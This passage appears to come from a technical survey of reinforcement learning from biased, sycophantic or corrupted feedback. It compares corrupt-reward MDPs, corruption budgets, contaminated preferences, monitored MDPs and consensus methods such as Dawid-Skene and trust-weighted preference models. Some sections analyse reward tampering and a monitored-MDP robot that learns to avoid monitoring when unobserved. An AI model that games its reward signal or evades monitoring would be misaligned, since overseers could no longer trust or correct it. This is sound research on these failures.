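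Ghasemi and Crowley describe objective decoupling as a "structural inevitability" for standard agents in social settings. That is too strong, since the proof assumes that the two optima differ, which depends on the evaluators. The result also applies only to learners that optimise the combined score. In the example, a learner that knew which two evaluators were honest could use only their feedback, and one that knew most evaluators were reversing their reports could choose whichever action scored lower. Both would soon stop losing anything. The proof doesn't rule out a learner that learns such facts for itself.

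### When evaluators react to the learner

The proof also requires each action's average report to stay fixed. Ghasemi and Crowley call $a_{soc}$ the "sycophantic" optimum, but a sycophantic evaluator's bias is by definition proportional to the learner's policy, so the average reports change as the learner learns.

Suppose every evaluator is a sycophant who adds to each action's score twice the probability that the learner takes it. Action A is still worth 1 and B is worth 0. A learner that starts out choosing each half the time sees scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, so it moves towards A. It moves towards B only if it starts out choosing A less than a quarter of the time. UCB1, the algorithm in the proof, should do better. It picks one action with certainty at each step, so an evaluator who flatters its current policy adds the full 2 points to whichever action it picks, and A still scores higher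 than B. The sycophants in Ghasemi and Crowley's grid-world simulation report a fixed false reward, which fits the proof but not the definition of a sycophant.

Reactive feedback is a problem for the usual definition of regret, as Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) showed in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. Ordinary regret compares the learner's score with what it would have scored by choosing differently at each step, but assumes that the source would still have reacted to what the learner actually did. If a robot offends everybody on its first day and then scores zero whatever it does, it has no ordinary regret from the second day on. Arora and colleagues instead propose *policy regret*, which compares the learner's score with what it would have scored by following the other course from the start.

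No learner can guarantee that its policy regret grows more slowly than *T* against every possible source. The proof resembles the example of the offended evaluators. A source can respond to one particular first move by lowering the learner's reward at every later step, and the learner cannot discover this without making the move. If the source's feedback depends only on the last *m* moves, however, the learner can repeat one action for a block of more than *m* steps, treat the average over the block as a single observation, and only then consider changing actions. Applied to a standard bandit algorithm, this method gives a policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$, compared with around $\sqrt{T}$ for ordinary regret.

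In another example, the source does the reverse of flattery and assigns each action a loss equal to the probability with which the learner was about to take it. The well-known algorithm EXP3 ends up spreading its choices evenly and incurs a constant loss per step, although sticking to any one action would have led to a much lower loss in the long run.

The distinction matters for the delivery robot that stays on route A (worth 5) instead of route B (worth 6) because its evaluator adds 2 points for whichever route it usually takes. If the robot drives each route long enough for the evaluator to get used to it, the robot observes rewards of 7 for A and 8 for B. Both include the same bonus, so the robot correctly chooses B. Low policy regret doesn't protect against flattery in general, because it still concerns observed reward. If the evaluator added 4 points for a habit of taking A and 2 for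 a habit of taking B, the robot would observe 9 for A and 8 for B and wrongly choose A.

A separate line of research treats such feedback as part of the decision process. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner's policy change both the rewards and the transition probabilities. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) observes that there is no fixed optimal policy to look for when the reward depends on the policy. The usual aim is a *performatively stable* policy, one that is best under the conditions it brings about. For the delivery robot, always taking A and always taking B are both stable. A developer who repeatedly collects scores, retrains the robot on them and deploys it can therefore settle on A permanently.

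The goal is to find the *performatively optimal* policy, which has the highest score once the evaluator has reacted. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier methods all aimed at stable policies, which can fall short of the optimal one by a constant amount. Their algorithm deploys slightly different policies, measures how the score changes with the reaction included, and adjusts the policy in the direction that raises the score. They prove that it finds the optimum in polynomial time if the environment reacts smoothly and a bonus for keeping the policy random is strong enough relative to the size of the reaction.

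The delivery robot again shows why the second condition matters. Let *p* be the share of trips by route A, and let the evaluator add 2*p* to A and 2(1 − *p*) to B. The robot's average score is

$$p(5+2p) + (1-p)\big(6+2(1-p)\big) = 4p^2 - 5p + 8$$

This is 7 if the robot always takes A and 8 if it always takes B, with a minimum at *p* = 0.625. A robot that starts above that value and improves by small steps moves towards always taking A, the worse policy. Adding a bonus of 2 times the policy's entropy (a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices) removes the dip, so the robot reaches the same policy from any starting point, taking A on about 12% of trips. It still loses 0.12 points of true reward per trip, so its true regret remains linear, but it would have lost almost a full point per trip had it kept its starting habit.

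A flattering evaluator doesn't guarantee decoupling the way a fixed bias can. Whether the learner goes wrong depends on where it starts and how it explores.

### The contextual social bandit

The trust methods in Ghasemi and Crowley's first paper give each evaluator a single weight for the whole task. Their second paper, *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (March 2026), deals with the "Jekyll & Hyde" evaluators. In its contextual bandit model, the learner sees a context *x* (a list of numbers describing the current case), chooses an action *a*, and receives from each evaluator the report $R^*(x,a) + b_m(x,a)$ plus noise. The first model already allowed the bias $b_m$ to vary with the state, but the second also allows trust to vary with the context.

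An evaluator's *trust region* is the set of contexts in which its bias is no larger than a fixed tolerance ε. Within that region, noise aside, its reports can reverse the order of two actions only if their values differ by less than 2ε. For example, if ε is 0.1 and two actions are worth 0.7 and 0.4, the reports are at worst 0.6 and 0.5, so the better action still ranks higher. If the actions are worth 0.7 and 0.55, the reports may be 0.6 and 0.65, and the learner picks the worse one. Each such mistake reduces the value obtained by at most 2ε, but the learner can keep making it, so Ghasemi and Crowley's regret bound includes a term proportional to ε times the number of steps.

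The region may have a simple shape. Some of Ghasemi and Crowley's simulated evaluators tell the truth on one side of a flat boundary through the space of contexts and reverse their reports on the other. The learner has to find each evaluator's boundary, which takes longer the more intricate the boundary can be. Ghasemi and Crowley measure this intricacy with the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that a family of boundaries can split into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can do this for three points but not for four, so their VC dimension is 3.

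Decoupling can now differ between contexts. Suppose all ten evaluators from before are truthful about arithmetic, but eight reverse their reports about politics, and four in five questions are about arithmetic. A learner that averages the reports separately for each subject eventually gets all the arithmetic questions right and all the politics questions wrong. It loses about 2,000 points over 10,000 questions, and the loss keeps growing at the same rate. Ghasemi and Crowley also prove that, for some bandits of this kind, no learner could avoid linear true regret using only the evaluators' reports.

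### Evaluators with no aims, and another "social MDP"

Ghasemi and Crowley divide social reinforcement learning into learning by watching others, learning to influence them, and learning from their explicit rewards and punishments. The social MDP belongs to the last group. The difficulty is judging how reliable this feedback is, whereas in ordinary multi-agent learning it is coordinating with other agents.

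They also say that the model captures evaluators' intentions and incentives, because each report comes from an evaluator with its own policy. It does so only partly, because none of its six components is a reward for the evaluators. Users of the model therefore can't derive what a self-interested evaluator would report and have to specify the bias by hand. The boundary with multi-agent learning is also less clear for sycophants than for evaluators with a fixed bias, because when the learner's policy changes the reports and the reports change the policy, the two sides are in something close to a game. Chen and Huang give the example of a recommender system as a leader and its users as followers, whose habits shift in response to what it recommends.

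An older model with the same name is all about aims. Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs*, a paper from a 2021 robotics conference, use "social MDP" for a process in which agents reason about one another's goals. Each agent has a physical goal, such as watering a tree, and a social goal towards each other agent. Leaving out the notation for goals and states, agent *i*'s reward at level *l* of reasoning is

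$$R_i^{\,l} = r_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \chi_{ij}\,\tilde{R}_j^{\,l-1} - c_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward from agent $i$'s own physical goal, $c_i$ is the cost of its action, and $\tilde{R}_j$ is its estimate of agent $j$'s reward. The weight $\chi_{ij}$ is positive if $i$'s goal is to help $j$ and negative if its goal is to hinder $j$. If a red robot estimates that a move is worth 3 points to a yellow robot, the move is worth 6 to the red robot with a weight of 2 and −3 with a weight of −1.

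The levels describe how deeply an agent reasons about other agents' goals. An agent at level 0 considers only its own physical goal. At level 1 it treats the others as having physical goals, and at level 2 it considers that they may also have social goals. In one simulated scene in *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs*, a yellow robot wants to water a tree, and a red robot brings it a watering can. At level 1, the yellow robot doesn't recognise this as help and follows the red robot around. At level 2, it works out where the red robot is heading and goes to meet it. In a second scene, the red robot is obstructive. The level 1 robot repeatedly tries and fails to get the can that is easiest for it to move, while the level 2 robot realises it is being obstructed and gives up on that can.

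The two models differ in what the agent has to infer. The yellow robot knows its own goal and has to infer the red robot's, whereas Ghasemi and Crowley's learner has to infer what it should be maximising and does not model what its evaluators want. The older model also cannot represent a false report in its current form, because every robot sees the whole state of the world and so cannot be misinformed about it. Tejwani and colleagues suggest that extending it so that agents also reason about one another's beliefs would cover attempts to convince another agent that something is true.

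## How the problem differs from a single corrupted reward signal

A learner that averages its evaluators' reports loses track of who sent which report. It is left with a single reward signal that may be wrong, a problem researchers had studied for years before the social MDP. Some of their models cap the number of situations the error affects, its total size, or the share of the data it touches. Others assume that the signal is sometimes missing but never false.

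### The corrupt reward MDP

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum score. Their *corrupt reward MDP* adds to an ordinary Markov decision process a corruption function $C_s$ for each state *s*, which turns the true reward into the observed one:

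$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(R^*(s))$$

Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The function $C_s$ turns every reward into 1 in the shower, where the sensor fails, and leaves the reward unchanged in a room where the sensor works. It can represent a faulty sensor, a software bug, a badly chosen reward or an agent that tampers with its own reward. It can also represent a fixed group of biased evaluators, because once the learner has averaged out their noise, the group has the same effect as one faulty sensor.

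If the corruption function could be anything, no learner can do well. Everitt and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem: the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs every world with a mirror image in which each true reward $R^*$ becomes $1-R^*$ and the corruption function makes up the difference, so that the observed rewards are identical. The learner cannot distinguish the two worlds and behaves the same way in both. Suppose that over *t* steps it earns *G* in the original world, where the best policy would earn *M* and the worst *m*. In the mirror world it earns *t* − *G*, and the best policy there earns *t* − *m*. Its two regrets are

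$$M - G \quad\text{and}\quad (t-m)-(t-G) = G - m$$

The two losses add up to *M* − *m*, the most that any policy could lose, so one of them must be at least half of that. For example, if the robot's sensor shows 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen, and the robot spends 70% of its time in the shower, it loses 0.3 per step if the readings are right and 0.7 if they are reversed. If it splits its time evenly, it loses 0.5 in both cases, and no policy has a smaller worst-case loss.

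A learner therefore needs some assumption that rules out one of the two worlds. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that receives feedback without knowing what it means, and assumes, roughly, that success is rare. Suppose a robot hears one of two sounds after each action. If random actions produce a buzz nine times in ten, the buzz must mean failure, because otherwise random actions would usually succeed. With this and some further assumptions about the feedback, the paper's algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

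### Limited corruption and quantilisation

Everitt and colleagues assume instead that some states are known to be safe and that at most *q* of the others are corrupt. They limit the number of corrupt states but not the size of the error, so in the shower example the observed reward can be 1 when the true reward is 0.

A learner that maximises observed reward can do badly even when few rewards are corrupt, and so can one that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. Suppose a house has 100 rooms with observed rewards spread evenly from 0.01 to 1, and a robot that maximises observed reward settles in the room that shows 1. The true reward in that room could be 0.01, and the true reward in the room that shows 0.01 could be 1. Only two rooms would then be corrupt, but the robot would lose 0.99 per step for as long as it stayed. The second learner can fail in the same way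 because it also settles on a favourite room and cannot test whether that room's reward is corrupt. This is a worst case, and the learner may have good reason to think it improbable.

Choosing less greedily reduces the damage. A *quantilising* agent explores every state, then picks one at random from all those whose observed reward reaches a threshold δ. Suppose one state in 1,000 is corrupt and high rewards are plentiful, in the sense that at least a share 1 − δ of states are worth δ or more. With δ = 0.968, about 32 states qualify and at most one of them is corrupt. The agent then earns at least 0.968 × (1 − 1/32), or about 0.94 per step, a loss of 0.06. The general bound on the loss per step is

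$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|\mathcal{S}|}\right)^2$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. It assumes that the agent can stay in whichever state it picks, which is rarely true outside simple problems.

Everitt and colleagues also tried this on a small grid with one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. With four goals, an ordinary learner observed an average reward of 0.92 but actually earned 0.009, while a quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 earned 0.77. With one goal, the same quantilising agent earned only 0.05. Choosing evenly between the goal and the corrupt tile should have earned about 0.45, so the program apparently did not behave quite as the theory describes.

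Biased evaluators can easily break the assumption behind quantilisation. If 80% of them dislike effort, as in Ghasemi and Crowley's hopping-robot simulation, they misjudge almost every state in which the robot moves, so *q* is close to the total number of states.

### Several vantage points on one state

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. If a short circuit corrupts the reward a robot perceives in the shower, the robot has no other information to contradict it. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled feedback*, in which an agent in state *s* receives a report about a state *s′*, which may differ from *s*. For example, a robot in the kitchen might ask a person whether standing in the shower is useful. The short circuit doesn't affect the answer because the robot hears it in the kitchen.

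If at most *q* vantage points are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of every state provided that each state meets one of two conditions:

- At least one safe state provides a report on it.
- More than 2*q* states provide reports on it.

Under the second condition, at most *q* reports are wrong, so more than *q* are right, and the right ones all agree because the model has no noise. A majority vote then gives the true reward. With *q* = 1, three vantage points are always enough, and two are enough if they agree. An agent that has learned every state's reward this way can then make its average regret shrink towards zero.

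Everitt and colleagues think an agent could realistically meet these conditions by learning from stories, which describe many situations and are available in many places, or from careful human evaluations in the lab. Watching a person act is less dependable, because actions mostly reveal the value of states close to the current one.

Several evaluators judging the same action are like several vantage points on one state. Ten evaluators satisfy the second condition if at most four are corrupt, but if eight could be corrupt, the learner would need at least 17. The condition therefore requires an honest majority, and its plausibility depends on why the reports are wrong. A short circuit in the shower leaves the kitchen unaffected, but a popular prejudice affects evaluators everywhere. Everitt and colleagues suggest that irrational or mistaken human judgments probably need different assumptions.

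### A budget for corruption

In click fraud, programs pose as users to make an advertisement look better or worse than it is. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, modelled this as a bandit in which an adversary can alter rewards before the learner sees them. If $r_t(a)$ is the genuine reward of action *a* at step *t* and $\tilde{r}_t(a)$ the altered one, a *corruption budget* C limits the total change:

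$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a \left|\tilde{r}_t(a)-r_t(a)\right| \le C$$

A corruption budget of order log *T* can be enough to mislead a standard algorithm, as in the poisoning attack described earlier. One such algorithm permanently drops any action that looks clearly worse than another, so false early rewards can make it drop the best action.

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, avoid this with an algorithm called BARBAR, for "Bad Arms get Recourse". It never drops an action. It works in ever longer periods and estimates how far each action falls short of the best using only data from the period just before. It then tries the worse-looking actions less often, in proportion to one over the square of their estimated shortfall. A lie told early on therefore has a limited effect. With *K* actions, whose true shortfalls are $\Delta_i$,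 the regret is at most of the order of

$$KC + \sum_i \frac{1}{\Delta_i}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. On the hardest problems, where regret is about √(*KT*) even with honest rewards, a budget of √(*T*/*K*) does not change its order. For two actions and a million steps, this budget is about 700.

A fixed group of biased evaluators quickly uses up the corruption budget. In the earlier example, eight of the ten evaluators reverse their reports, which lowers the average for action A from 1 to 0.2. This change of 0.8 at every step uses up 700 units in under 900 steps. Over the whole run, *C* is 0.8*T*, so the term *KC* is 1.6*T*. The guarantee is then empty, because 1.6*T* is more than the learner would lose by choosing the wrong action every time.

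Any guarantee on the learner's loss must include a term proportional to the total corruption C, even if the learner knows C in advance. Gupta and colleagues show this with two actions worth 0 and 1, and an adversary who tosses a coin at each of *T* steps to decide whether to swap their rewards. The expected corruption is *T*/2, and the learner cannot tell the two actions apart. It therefore loses at least *T*/2 on average either in this case or in the one where the other action is better. The same term appears in newer results for contextual bandits, such as the bound in *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026).

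A learner that does not know C faces a further trade-off if the adversary sees each action before altering its reward, as an evaluator usually does. According to *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026), if an algorithm's regret on honest data is at most $R_T$ in problems with *d* features, corruption of order $R_T/d$ can make its regret linear. A better guarantee on honest data therefore lowers the amount of corruption needed.

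A learner may still succeed when its guarantee is empty. Adding 0.1 to every score makes C equal to 0.1*T* but leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) constructs a case in which corruption is proportional to *T* but the best action stays the same. Objective decoupling depends on whether the corruption makes a different action rank highest, and the budget measures only how much the rewards change.

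The budget papers also differ in how they measure regret. Lykouris and colleagues use the altered rewards, which gives observed regret and treats a fraudulent click as if it were worth something to the advertiser. By that measure, EXP3 has regret of about √*T* at any level of corruption. Gupta and colleagues argue that in cases like click fraud the learner should do well on the genuine rewards, which is what true regret measures.

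### A contaminated share of the data

A fixed group of unreliable reporters supplies a constant share of the reports over time, so a model that limits this share suits such a group better. In *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026), for example, the reward at each step is arbitrary with probability ε. It could be a million even if every genuine reward is below 1.

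*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to preferences collected in advance. An attacker who has inspected all the comparisons can alter up to a share ε of them, including the verdicts and the records of behaviour that people compared. Given ε, the learner fits a reward model by *trimmed likelihood*, choosing the rewards that make the best-fitting share 1 − ε of the comparisons most probable and ignoring the rest. In practice, the algorithm fits the model, sets aside the comparisons that are least probable under it, refits, and repeats.

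This example uses 400 comparisons of the earlier pair of answers, whose true reward gap is 1.10, and again assumes that some people always choose the worse answer.

| Share who always choose the worse answer | Votes for better and worse answer | Fitted gap | Fitted gap after trimming that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 285 and 115 | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| 40% | 180 and 220 | −0.20 | −2.40 |

At 5%, trimming removes 20 votes for the worse answer and recovers the true gap. At 40%, the worse answer already has more votes, so trimming removes 160 votes for the better answer and makes the mistake much larger.

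Mandal and colleagues' guarantees bound how much worse the learned policy can be than the best one. The bound grows with ε, at a rate that depends on how well the data cover the possible situations. It is nearly proportional to ε with the best coverage, and to √ε or the fourth root of ε under weaker conditions. For ε = 1%, these terms are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, each multiplied by factors that include a power of the task's length. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends the model to several learners.

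The value of ε also depends on what counts as one piece of data. If two of ten evaluators are biased, a fifth of the individual reports are bad. But if the learner averages the ten reports before looking for outliers, every data point is contaminated, because each average includes two bad reports.

### Rewards that nobody reports

Feedback can also be missing. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, describe a household robot whose owner is sometimes out. If the robot spills water while nobody is watching, it receives no penalty, but the spill is just as bad. Their model separates the environment, which always generates a reward, from a *monitor*, which determines whether the robot sees that reward. The monitor has its own states and actions, such as switching on a camera, and may penalize the robot for using it.

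If a missing reward is treated as zero, the robot learns to avoid monitoring when it would be penalized. Suppose that going from room B to room A loses 10 points and coming back earns 2, while a round trip from B to room C loses 1 and earns 1. A robot that asks for monitoring only on its way back from A sees a gain of 2 points per round trip but actually loses 8, so it prefers A to C even though the trip to C breaks even. Ignoring the unmonitored steps also fails. In Parisi and colleagues' tests on a small grid, a robot that did this learned to seek monitoring all the time, and it moved at random when the monitor was off and it could not simply ask for monitoring.

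Only one of the five methods compared found the best policy in all three versions of the grid. It keeps a running average of the rewards it has seen for each state and action, and uses that average whenever the reward is missing. This method provably works if the robot can reach every combination of states, can eventually see the reward for every action, and has a monitor that shows either the true reward or nothing.

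A monitored MDP would suit Cobot's users who stopped giving feedback because they were satisfied, provided that their earlier ratings were honest and their tastes had not changed. It does not suit a flatterer, who gives feedback at every step but misreports the reward. The learner in a social MDP never sees the true reward in training, so exploration cannot reveal it. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) classifies problems in which rewards are never visible as hopeless. Occasional audits that reveal the true reward change this, because they act as a truthful monitor that usually reports nothing.

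### The models compared

| Model | Who or what causes the error | Does the learner know the source? | What is bounded | What the learner may assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt reward MDP | A faulty sensor, bug, poorly chosen reward or tampering | There is only one | The number of corrupt states | Some states are safe; for quantilisation, high rewards are common |
| Decoupled feedback | The same, depending on where the agent is | Yes, the state that the report comes from | The number of corrupt vantage points, *q* | Each state is visible from a safe state or from more than 2*q* states |
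| Corruption budget | An adversary | There is only one | The total change, C | Genuine rewards follow fixed distributions; sometimes C is known |
| Contaminated preferences | An attacker who edits the data | No | The share of altered comparisons, ε | ε is known; honest choices follow the Bradley-Terry model |
| Monitored MDP | An absent supervisor or a broken sensor | There is only one | For the guarantee, false reports are ruled out | Every reward is visible sooner or later |
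| Social MDP | Evaluators with their own biases | Yes | Nothing, in the definition itself | Nothing, until the designer adds an honest majority or an audit |

Ghasemi and Crowley justify their model by saying that standard robust methods assume noise to be "symmetric and centered", whereas social bias points in one direction. This is true of methods that rely on averaging and nearly true of some methods that tolerate flipped verdicts. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) analyses a checker that, with probability *p*, reverses its verdicts on a whole group of answers. When the checker scores every answer in the group, the average training signal is 1 − 2*p* times the correct one. With *p* = 0.3, it is 40% as strong but still points the right way. The paper notes that this is a property of that particular rule and not of faulty checkers in general.

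Ghasemi and Crowley's claim is wrong about corruption budgets and contamination. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) models the learner's reward as the true value plus zero-mean noise plus a separate corruption term, which the adversary can push in the same direction at every step. The social MDP has the same three terms and differs only in the limit on corruption. Mandal and colleagues' attacker can likewise make every altered comparison favour the same answer. Elsewhere in the paper, Ghasemi and Crowley say more accurately that robust methods typically depend on consensus or on treating errors as a minority of outliers. The older models exclude errors that are both lasting and widespread enough to change which action looks best.

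### What several identifiable sources add and cost

Several feedback sources provide redundancy because the learner can compare their answers to the same question; with ten evaluators, it has ten answers to compare. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) studies an adversary who sees each honest preference label and can flip up to C of them. The learner there gets only one label for each attempt at the task, so it cannot get a second one to check for a flip.

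Knowing who sent each report also lets the learner build a track record for each source. Suppose ten evaluators send 100 reports each, and eight are always right while two always reverse the truth. If the reports are anonymous, checking ten at random exposes about two of the 200 false ones. If the reports are named, checking one from each evaluator identifies both unreliable evaluators, and the learner can discard or reverse all 200 of their reports. This works because each evaluator is consistent. It would fail for a "Jekyll & Hyde" evaluator, who is reliable on some subjects but not others, unless the learner kept a separate record for each subject. The learner also needs some independent way to check reports, because contradictory reports alone can be consistent with either of two mirror-image worlds.

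The older models already allow for collusion, because their guarantees hold for any pattern of errors as long as the number of bad sources stays within an assumed limit. That limit is hard to justify when the sources are people. An engineer may know that at most one sensor in a thousand fails, but nobody has such a figure for evaluators whose errors coincide. The number of bad sources can also grow during training if evaluators imitate each other. Ghasemi and Crowley simulate this with a network in which bias spreads between connected evaluators.

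Evaluators also have incentives and, unlike a broken sensor, can change their behavior when the learner stops using their feedback. A dishonest reviewer who loses influence can post accurate reviews until the learner trusts them again, or open a new account with no record.

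## Judging sources by their agreement with one another

A *consensus method* estimates the truth, or the reliability of each source, only from how the sources agree with one another. Designers use these methods when they have no known correct answers to check against, as is usually the case with human preferences. The methods range in complexity from taking a median to jointly training a neural network and a trust weight for every source.

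### Mean, median and majority vote

Suppose five evaluators score an answer 6, 7, 7, 8 and 100. The mean is 25.6 and the median is 7. Statisticians describe this difference with the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of reports someone must control to move the result as far as they like. Out of 100 reports, they would need to control only one to do this to the mean, but 50 for the median.

A smaller group can still shift the median somewhat. If honest scores scatter around 7 with a standard deviation of 2, and 30% of evaluators always report something much higher, the median rises to about 8.1. If the liars report 100, the mean rises to 34.9, so the median is far better. If the scale stops at 10, the mean rises only to about 7.9, slightly closer to 7 than the median, because the scale limits how much the liars can exaggerate.

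The median preserves rankings better than the mean. In the earlier example, just over a sixth of the panel could reverse the ranking of two actions by average, but adversaries need half the panel to reverse the ranking by median. However, with honest reports and normally distributed noise, the median needs about 57% more reports than the mean to be equally precise. The median also offers some protection against evaluators who strategically distort their answers (see the later section on this problem).

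For yes-or-no answers, the median is the majority vote, which gives an expert and someone who guesses at random the same weight, no matter how many questions each has answered.

### Dawid and Skene's procedure

Patient records contain mistakes, and often nobody knows the true entry. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate anyway. Their procedure alternates between estimating the true entries from the current error rates and estimating the error rates from the current entries.

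Suppose evaluators A, B and C answer the same 20 yes-or-no questions, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right. All three agree on 12 questions. C alone disagrees with the others on five, B alone on two, and A alone on one. If we treat the majority answer as correct for now, A is right on 19 of the 20 questions (95%), B on 18 (90%) and C on 15 (75%).

On the question where A disagrees with both B and C, either A is right and the other two are wrong, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.024, or A is wrong and the other two are right, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.034. A's answer therefore has a 41% chance of being correct, although it lost the vote two to one. The same calculation for the other patterns of agreement gives the third column of this table.

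| Pattern | Questions | Chance that the majority is right, first pass | Once the estimates settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 12 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| C alone disagrees | 5 | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| B alone disagrees | 2 | 86.4% | 95.7% |
| A alone disagrees | 1 | 58.7% | 20.7% |

To finish the round, the procedure re-estimates each source's accuracy from the probabilities that its answers are correct. A's expected number of correct answers is 12 × 0.998 + 5 × 0.983 + 2 × 0.864 + 0.413, or 19.03, so A's accuracy rises to 95.2%. B's falls to 88.8% and C's to 71.9%. On the third pass, the answer that only A gave becomes the more probable one. The accuracies settle at about 98%, 86% and 71%.

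In this small case, ordinary algebra gives the same result. A and B agree on 85% of the questions, A and C on 70%, and B and C on 65%. If $p_A$ is A's accuracy, write $a = 2p_A - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect source, 0 for a coin-tosser and −1 for a perfect liar, and define *b* and *c* in the same way. When errors are independent, twice the agreement rate minus one equals the product of the two sources' values:

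$$ab = 0.7, \qquad ac = 0.4, \qquad bc = 0.3$$

One solution is *a* = 0.97, *b* = 0.72 and *c* = 0.41. The values −0.97, −0.72 and −0.41 also solve the equations, but they would mean that all three evaluators are usually wrong. The procedure reached the positive solution only because it started from the majority vote.

The algebra also shows how much the estimates depend on the sources making errors independently. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, B is right 70% of the time, and C copies B. B and C then always agree, and each agrees with A on 66% of questions. From these rates, the equations estimate that B and C are 100% accurate and that A, the best source, is 66% accurate. The errors of the AI judges in Kohli's panel were correlated enough to push the estimates in the same direction, even though the judges did not copy one another.

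Dawid and Skene's full model gives each source a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the source reports each answer for each true answer. It can represent a doctor who records moderate cases as severe but never the reverse. If $\pi_k$ is how common the true answer *k* is, and $\phi_n(k,j)$ is the chance that source *n* reports *j* when the truth is *k*, then after reports $r_1, r_2, \dots$

$$P(\text{truth is } k) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_n \phi_n(k, r_n)$$

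The product assumes independence. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls such probabilistic models a milestone in combining labels, after years of majority voting. They need more data than a vote because, for a five-point scale, they must estimate 20 numbers per source. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out that the model doesn't account for how hard each question is.

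### Adding reliability to a preference model

Preference models handle difficulty better, because the Bradley-Terry model already makes errors more likely when two rewards are close. There are two common ways to add a reliability for each source. Let Δ be the reward gap between two options and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) the logistic function. Crowd-BT, a model from 2013, supposes that source *k* reports its Bradley-Terry judgment with probability $q_k$ and reverses it otherwise:

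$$P_k = q_k\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-q_k)\,\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The alternative, a scaled model, multiplies the gap by a reliability $\alpha_k$, so that $P_k = \sigma(\alpha_k \Delta)$. Both models can represent honest, random and reversed sources, but they predict different accuracy on easy questions, where the gap is large. A source that picks the better option 70% of the time when the gap is 1.10 fits either *q* = 0.9 in Crowd-BT or α = 0.77 in the scaled model. When the gap is 5, Crowd-BT predicts that this source will be right 89% of the time, compared with 98% under the scaled model. Crowd-BT is therefore better suited to someone who sometimes clicks the wrong button than to someone who struggles only with close calls, for whom the scaled model is a better fit.

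Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit the scaled model with BoRaEM, a Dawid-Skene-style procedure, and test it on comparisons with known answers. In one dataset, 4,091 crowdworkers judged which of two faces was older. BoRaEM ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for a method that ignores reliability. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, BoRaEM scored 69.6% and the method that ignores reliability scored 68.0%, while Crowd-BT did best with 70.0%.

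These gains are tiny, perhaps because the makers of the face dataset had already removed workers who failed on obvious pairs. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers and liars, who made up as much as 44% of the workforce, methods that ignored reliability got much worse, while BoRaEM and similar methods held up best. Estimating reliability is therefore mainly useful as protection when many workers may be unreliable.

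### Trust, ignore or invert

The face rankings concern a fixed list of items. A robot learning from preferences keeps producing new behaviour, and what it produces depends on the reward it has learned so far. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, bring source reliability into this loop with a method called TriTrust-PBRL, or TTP. A neural network predicts a reward for every step, and *R*(τ) is the total for a clip of behaviour τ. Each expert *k* has a signed trust weight $\alpha_k$, and the chance that the expert prefers clip *i* to clip *j* is

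$$P_k(\tau_i \succ \tau_j) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,[R(\tau_i)-R(\tau_j)]\big)$$

When two clips' rewards differ by 2, an expert with trust 1 picks the better clip 88% of the time, an expert with trust 0 picks it 50% of the time, and an expert with trust −1 picks it 12% of the time. If the expert with trust −1 votes for the worse clip, that vote is evidence for the better clip, so training raises the better clip's reward. Filtering out this expert would discard that evidence.

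Training adjusts rewards and trust weights to make the recorded choices more probable. Let *y* be 1 if the expert chose clip *i* and 0 otherwise, and let $\Delta R$ be the current reward gap. The slope of the loss with respect to trust is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_k} = \sum \big[\sigma(\alpha_k \Delta R) - y\big]\,\Delta R$$

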